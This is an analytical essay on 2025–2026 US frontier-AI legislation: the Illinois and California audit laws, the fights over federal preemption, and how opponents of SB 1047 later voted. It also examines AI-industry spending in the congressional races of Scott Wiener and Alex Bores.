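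Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said the sponsors were comfortable keeping the audits in because small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Some advocates wanted more, and one told WTTW News that the bill was a positive but incremental step and still a low baseline (*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

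### Why did Pritzker accept what California had dropped?

Pritzker had little to gain from a veto. Illinois legislators can override one with three-fifths of each house, or 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate, and the bill had passed with far more. But he had already indicated that he would sign it, so he might have done so even without the prospect of an override.

The local economy probably mattered too. No leading developer of frontier models has its headquarters in Illinois, so the companies that will pay for the audits are mostly Californian. Newsom had said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI, while Pritzker had no comparable industry to lose. This fits the idea that local economic interest makes Democrats more cautious about regulating AI, though one state is a small sample.

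In 2026, two months after Pritzker signed SB 315, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which left audits of frontier developers voluntary. A change in opinion over time therefore can't be the only reason the two states differed. The governors weren't the only reason either, since California's legislature never sent Newsom a bill requiring audits of these developers in 2025 or 2026.

The content of the audits had also become easier to accept. Auditors under SB 1047 would have judged whether a company took reasonable care, but the Illinois law follows the California and New York model of published plans, so its auditors do not have to make that judgment.

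Other Democratic governors took different courses that year. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a replacement for his state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many of the act's testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, although Musk had endorsed SB 1047.

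The Illinois act also stops cities and counties from passing their own AI rules. Illinois Democrats thus accepted the argument against a patchwork of laws within their state, even as they added to the national one. That national patchwork is fairly simple for frontier developers so far, because the three state laws share most of their definitions. A company can write one framework and follow the strictest deadline.

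### The attempt to stop state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years through a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since only one senator voted against removal, the parties' support for it differed by at most about two percentage points.

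The senators were less united than the margin suggests. By November, supporters of the ban were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. After that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the AI that states buy for their own use, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

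An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump could sue and withhold money, but he needed a court or Congress to overturn SB 53. The threat did not deter Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Republicans outside Washington often sided with the states. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said Trump's order could not displace state legislation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed broad preemption and had proposed his own law on safety protocols and incident reports (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State politicians of both parties therefore opposed the White House on preemption, though the dispute also divided Democrats from Republicans.

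### What SB 1047's opponents did next

Nine California Democrats in the House had opposed SB 1047. Two of them, Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, left Congress in January 2025. The other seven, as House members, took no part in the Senate's vote, so the best evidence of their positions is what they signed and said.

On 26 November 2025, Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, and 80 colleagues wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose both the new ban and Trump's planned order. Pelosi, Khanna and Bera signed the letter, which describes SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

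Luz Rivas, who also signed, was one of the six Assembly Democrats who added late no votes on SB 1047. She then won Cárdenas's seat. She never had a chance to vote on SB 53, so her signature is the first sign that she approved of a law on frontier models.

Three of the seven remaining opponents (43%) signed, as did 15 of the other 36 California Democrats in the House (42%). Members who had opposed SB 1047 were therefore about as likely as the others to defend SB 53 against Washington. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the opponents as a group objected to state regulation of frontier AI.

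The signers argued that Congress should not stop the states while it had no meaningful protections of its own. Congress had none in August 2024 either, so Pelosi, Khanna and Bera seem to have objected more to the content of SB 1047 than to a state passing it. SB 53 also addressed Pelosi and Khanna's complaints about the earlier bill's effect on open models and start-ups.

The change of president is another possible reason. In 2024, leaving AI to the federal government meant leaving it partly to the Biden administration, which these members trusted, but a year later it meant leaving it to Trump. Democrats who defended SB 53 were also resisting a Republican president, and the letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

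### Lofgren's partial change

Lofgren did not sign Matsui's letter, but she opposed Trump's order as soon as he issued it. She called it unlawful and asked him to work with Congress on a federal standard (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025)).

She went further at a hearing in January 2026, saying that while there was no federal framework, "we should be encouraging states to experiment" with ways to protect their citizens (Lofgren (2026)). There was no federal framework in August 2024 either, when she and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

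Lofgren left herself room to hold both positions by saying she wasn't defending every state AI law. She added that Newsom had vetoed some inappropriate bills "with the support of the delegation". She didn't name SB 1047, but it is the obvious example. That overstated the delegation's agreement, since only nine of California's 40 Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill.

So Lofgren now defends the states' freedom to regulate AI but not this use of that freedom. Her examples of harm at the hearing were sexual images made by xAI's chatbot Grok and chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves or others. This is consistent with what she told Wiener in 2024, that present harms deserved more attention than hypothetical ones.

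### Scott Peters and the federal alternative

Of SB 1047's opponents, Scott Peters of San Diego later acted most consistently with the argument that Congress should set the rules. In June 2026 he backed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

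The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. A company that failed to comply could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

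Peters had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which required annual audits. Less than two years later, he supported a federal draft with audits twice a year. He would have had no reason to support the draft if he had merely wanted to spare the companies from regulation. His support doesn't show that he would accept everything in SB 1047, since the draft relied mainly on disclosure and audits.

| Opponent of SB 1047 | Later record on state AI laws |
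|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi | Signed the letter defending SB 53 |
| Ro Khanna | Signed the letter defending SB 53 |
| Ami Bera | Signed the letter defending SB 53 |
| Zoe Lofgren | Defended state experiments, but still supported Newsom's vetoes |
| Scott Peters | Backed a federal draft that would have displaced some state laws |
| Nanette Barragán | Did not sign the letter |
| Lou Correa | Did not sign the letter |
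| Anna Eshoo | Left Congress in January 2025 |
| Tony Cárdenas | Left Congress in January 2025 |

Many reasons could explain why Barragán and Correa didn't sign the letter. Lofgren didn't sign it either, though she agreed with much of it.

Eshoo's successor, Sam Liccardo, who represents Palo Alto, has been friendlier to regulation of this kind. He says catastrophic risk is his priority and wants Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation. He told Saxena, for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that the large developers and the safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits. A member from Silicon Valley can more easily support a bill when the companies there accept its main features.

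### A ceiling or a floor

Most House Democrats with a leading role in AI policy rejected the draft. On the day it appeared, the three co-chairs of their AI commission, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*). The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, said it welcomed serious regulation but would not accept limits on the states.

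Trahan signed Matsui's letter six months before publishing her own draft, which would have displaced state laws. The two are compatible, because the letter objected to blocking state protections without federal ones to replace them, and her draft offered some federal protections.

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into smaller bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. As introduced, it would have barred states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could have kept their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. The bill thus targeted laws like SB 53 and would have left most laws on present harms alone. Trahan's office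 said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

This kind of preemption makes the federal rule a ceiling, because no state can require more. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rule a floor instead. States could keep laws that protect people better than the federal act, which would override only weaker ones.

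If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and made that a floor, New York could keep its own 72-hour rule and another state could require reports within 48 hours, but California's 15 days would be too long. If it were a ceiling, no state could require reports within 48 hours. It would be harder to compare a state law that allowed ten days but required reports of many more kinds of incident, and a court would have to decide whether that law was more protective.

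Lieu had not joined the House members who opposed SB 1047, and he has become one of the main Democratic voices on whether federal AI rules should displace state ones. He accepts that they can, but would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system if its training used more than $100 million of computing and it earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047 had the same cost threshold and also required a shutdown capability.

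By 1 December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that begins in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to pass a federal AI bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

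## Did the dispute carry over into elections between Democrats?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, both ran for Congress in 2026. Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco, although Pelosi had endorsed his opponent. Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, after an industry-funded group spent more than $8 million against him. AI was an issue in both campaigns, but neither man's main rival opposed regulating it, so the results don't show whether voters favored regulation.

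### Wiener against Chan

Wiener launched his campaign in October 2025, before Pelosi had said whether she would run again (Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025)). She announced her retirement in November, and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, entered the race two weeks later. Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former software engineer and congressional aide, was already running. Pelosi endorsed Chan on 18 May 2026, two weeks before the primary.

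California's primary sends the top two candidates to the November election regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other. The primary figures below come from SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). The November figures come from the Associated Press count in Israel National News' *Jewish Democrat Scott Wiener declares victory in race for Pelosi's seat*. Both counts were incomplete.

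| Candidate | Primary, 2 June (about half counted) | General election, 3 November (57% counted) |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | 41.3% | 55.5% |
| Connie Chan | 28.6% | 44.5% |
| Saikat Chakrabarti | 14.9% | Eliminated |

Chan conceded on 4 November, though she expected the remaining ballots to narrow Wiener's 11-point lead significantly. Chakrabarti had endorsed her after the primary. Their combined primary share was 43.5%, close to her share in the general election. This is a rough comparison of two partial counts, but it gives little sign that five months of campaigning moved many voters.

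### What the candidates wanted to do about AI

Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, went further than SB 53. It calls for a federal AI regulator, minimum safety standards for developers, independent checks and steep fines. A court could stop a company from developing AI if it repeatedly and wilfully broke the standards. Wiener had returned to the main idea of SB 1047, that the law should require safety as well as disclosure. The platform also claims that SB 1047 passed the legislature 32–1, but that was the Senate's first vote, and the final votes were much closer.

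Chan doubted that AI was advancing as fast as the companies claimed. In an April interview with Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, she said AI might turn out to be a bubble. She wanted separate rules for AI in health care, education, entertainment and the workplace, and she wanted safety and jobs to take priority. Newsom's veto message had similarly favored regulating how AI is used.

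But Chan also supported a nationwide moratorium on building data centres until Congress passed comprehensive rules on AI. Wiener opposed the moratorium. In August he told Mission Local (2026) that companies would build data centres overseas and the government would lose leverage over them. SB 1047 would have let a developer keep growing if it took reasonable care, while a moratorium would restrict companies regardless of how careful they were. Anyone who opposed SB 1047 for fear of driving companies away had more reason to fear Chan's proposal. Pelosi and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, still endorsed her.

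The California Federation of Labor Unions had supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, but it endorsed Chan over Wiener, who wrote both bills. Chan and Wiener both opposed federal preemption of state law.

In 2026, Wiener's rivals accused him of being too close to the AI industry, which his opponents in 2024 had accused him of threatening. Chakrabarti said Wiener had watered down his AI rules after meeting lobbyists and that an AI super PAC was now rewarding him, according to New India Abroad. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) Wiener had weakened SB 1047 after talks with companies, and SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for. But that doesn't show he traded weaker rules for election support, since donors also support politicians who already agree with them.

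Wiener made the accusation easier to make in August, when his campaign launched a chatbot that parodied Chan as an AI trained to say no to everything. The chatbot used Anthropic's technology, according to Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic*, and Chan's spokesman called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI". Pelosi and other Democratic women signed a letter calling the chatbot a "gross misuse of technology". Wiener apologised and took it down (KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

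### Why did Pelosi endorse Chan?

Pelosi said Chan understood San Francisco and was ready to fight for it. She also gave a broader reason, that "we have to have women at the table", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). The same article says Wiener's early entry "appeared to irk her". According to KTVU, he had pledged to run only if she announced she was not seeking re-election. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* describes her endorsement as "widely seen as a rebuke" of a longtime ally.

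It is plausible that Pelosi resented Wiener, but the claim rests on observers' impressions, and none of these reports quotes her or anyone she had confided in. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Los Angeles Times columnist Mark Barabak also suggested that she might have resented Wiener for blocking her daughter Christine's path to the seat. Eric Jaye, a San Francisco political strategist, told Barabak that Pelosi wanted to choose her own successor, as the leader of a political machine would.

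Pelosi had also backed Chan for re-election as a supervisor in 2024, when Chan won by 1,301 votes (Gazetteer SF's *With dueling endorsements, Connie Chan and Saikat Chakrabarti come out swinging*). That year Pelosi also endorsed Dean Preston, a socialist supervisor, over a more centrist opponent, so supporting a candidate to her left was not out of character.

AI policy is an unlikely reason for Pelosi's endorsement, because she signed the letter defending SB 53, Wiener's own law, a month after he entered the race. The endorsement also doesn't disprove her 2024 denial that elections had influenced her view of SB 1047, since if Wiener's early entry angered her, it did so more than a year after she opposed the bill.

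Newsom had said he would endorse someone in the race, but he hadn't by election day. Barmann (2026) speculates in *Newsom, Possibly Afraid of Pelosi's Wrath, Declines to Endorse* that he feared angering Pelosi.

### Housing, labour and Israel

**Housing** was probably a more familiar reason than AI to choose between Wiener and Chan. Wiener had spent years passing state laws to make cities allow more homes, and he portrayed Chan as an obstructionist. Beyond Chron's *San Francisco's Election* (2026), a commentary that favours building, treats his victory as proof that voters want more market-rate housing. It points out that two local candidates who supported denser building had won easily in June. The three wins together are better evidence than Wiener's alone, though all three candidates had other advantages.

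Labour groups mostly supported Chan, including the California Teachers Association and the state labour federation. Wiener was backed by the public employees' union AFSCME, a carpenters' union and Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers. Huerta's endorsement surprised Chan's supporters, according to *Wiener Lands Endorsement From Dolores Huerta* (Maxwell, 2026).

Both candidates accused **Israel** of genocide in Gaza, but Chan wanted a full arms embargo, while Wiener would have continued to supply defensive systems. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, announced a $60,000 advertising campaign for Wiener in the primary. Wiener's position also lost him support. He had resigned as co-chair of the legislature's Jewish caucus after accusing Israel of genocide (JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi* (2026)).

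A San Franciscan could therefore have voted for Wiener because of apartments, experience or Israel without ever having heard of SB 1047.

### Bores and the campaign against him

Bores put AI at the centre of his campaign. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models, a possible kill switch, and payments to displaced workers, funded by taxes on AI. He finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 87% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

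Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single national set of AI rules, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its donors include the AI company Perplexity, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, though Brockman's gifts are personal and OpenAI is not listed as a donor.

Leading the Future ran ads attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, taken donations from its employees, and received support from rival super PACs. The ads could have persuaded even a voter who wanted stricter AI laws than Bores did, so even if he lost because of them, the result would not show that voters rejected the RAISE Act.

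Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him, over twice as much.

| Group | Spending in the race | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $8 million against Bores | Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Over $13 million for Bores | Part of Public First, a network to which Anthropic has given money |
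| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million for Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million for Bores | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |

Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign, so both sides received money from people who earned their living from AI.

But Lasher also had endorsements from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Hochul, both of whom he had worked for. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million to support him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent more than $18 million that helped Lasher, about as much as Bores received from the safety groups.

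Lasher didn't campaign as the industry's candidate. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race.

### Anthropic's money and the race in San Francisco

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, in early 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic later told Transformer that it had barred the group from spending the first gift on campaign advertising, although news reports had widely assumed that the money would be used for that (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). It applied the same restriction to the second gift (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, 2026).

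The restricted money could still help the group campaign, because nonprofits of this kind usually have to keep election spending below half of their total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education and raised $30 million from other donors, it could spend all $30 million on elections, which would be 43% of its total. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to keep election spending below $15 million.

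Individuals at Anthropic faced no such restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). News outlets reported different totals for the staff's donations to Public First, $1.26 million and $2.2 million, according to *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares news coverage.

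In San Francisco, Public First Action reportedly put "another $3 million" behind Wiener in October. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the figure to the outlet Punchbowl News, so it is less certain than a sum from an election filing. Federal filings show that Wiener's own campaign had raised more than $4.5 million by the end of June, compared with nearly $1.1 million for Chan. Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, and the two candidates entered the last weeks with equal amounts to spend, according to *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026). Another $3 million would therefore have given Wiener a large advantage.

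Nobody reported comparable AI industry spending for Chan. As of late June, Bores was still the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, so the group had not opposed Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, in his primary. It may have thought a strong favourite was a poor target, or that Chan's moratorium would be worse for its donors.

### Did AI money or AI policy change either result?

A fair test of the spending would compare each candidate's support with what it would have been without it. Betting odds don't make that comparison. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the New York race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the primary. Some observers concluded that the attacks had helped him by making him better known. But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mainly at the expense of the other candidates.

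The polls don't settle it either. Bores trailed by nine points in April, was within four points or slightly ahead in May, and lost by about four. Much of the money for him arrived late, so it may have failed to help or may have prevented a larger defeat. The result would have changed if a little over 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores. Advertising could have had an effect of that size that would be undetectable in a single election.

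Polls could be more useful if pollsters asked voters which issues decided their choice. Better still, researchers could randomly assign voters to see either an advertisement about AI regulation or a different one, then compare their answers. The closest evidence from California is a University of Southern California poll in which half of voters supported a moratorium on data centres. *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, a post by The Phoenix Project, a group hostile to Wiener, cites the poll. Wiener opposed a moratorium and won, which suggests that many of his voters disagreed with him about it or cared more about something else, but the poll doesn't show how much AI mattered to them.

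AI became harder for the candidates to avoid. Campaign workers in San Francisco prepared for more pointed questions after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). Voters who ask about AI may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Another approach is to compare many races. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that Leading the Future also supported a Republican in North Carolina and two Democrats in Illinois, while the Public First network advertised for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn in her campaign for governor of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. Counting each side's winners would be misleading, because groups often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. A sound comparison would use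 polls from before the advertising began to match these candidates with similar ones who received no such money. It would also have to separate advertisements by subject. Those for Blackburn were about children's safety online, so her result could offer little evidence about catastrophic risk as an election issue.

Leading the Future may also have wanted to influence politicians more than voters. Transformer compares its campaign with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to others. Democratic governors still signed frontier AI laws after Bores's defeat. Pritzker signed Illinois's compulsory audits into law 13 days after the New York primary, and Newsom signed two audit laws in September. This is only weak evidence that the defeat didn't deter Democrats, since Pritzker had already indicated that he would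 sign and OpenAI supported the California laws.
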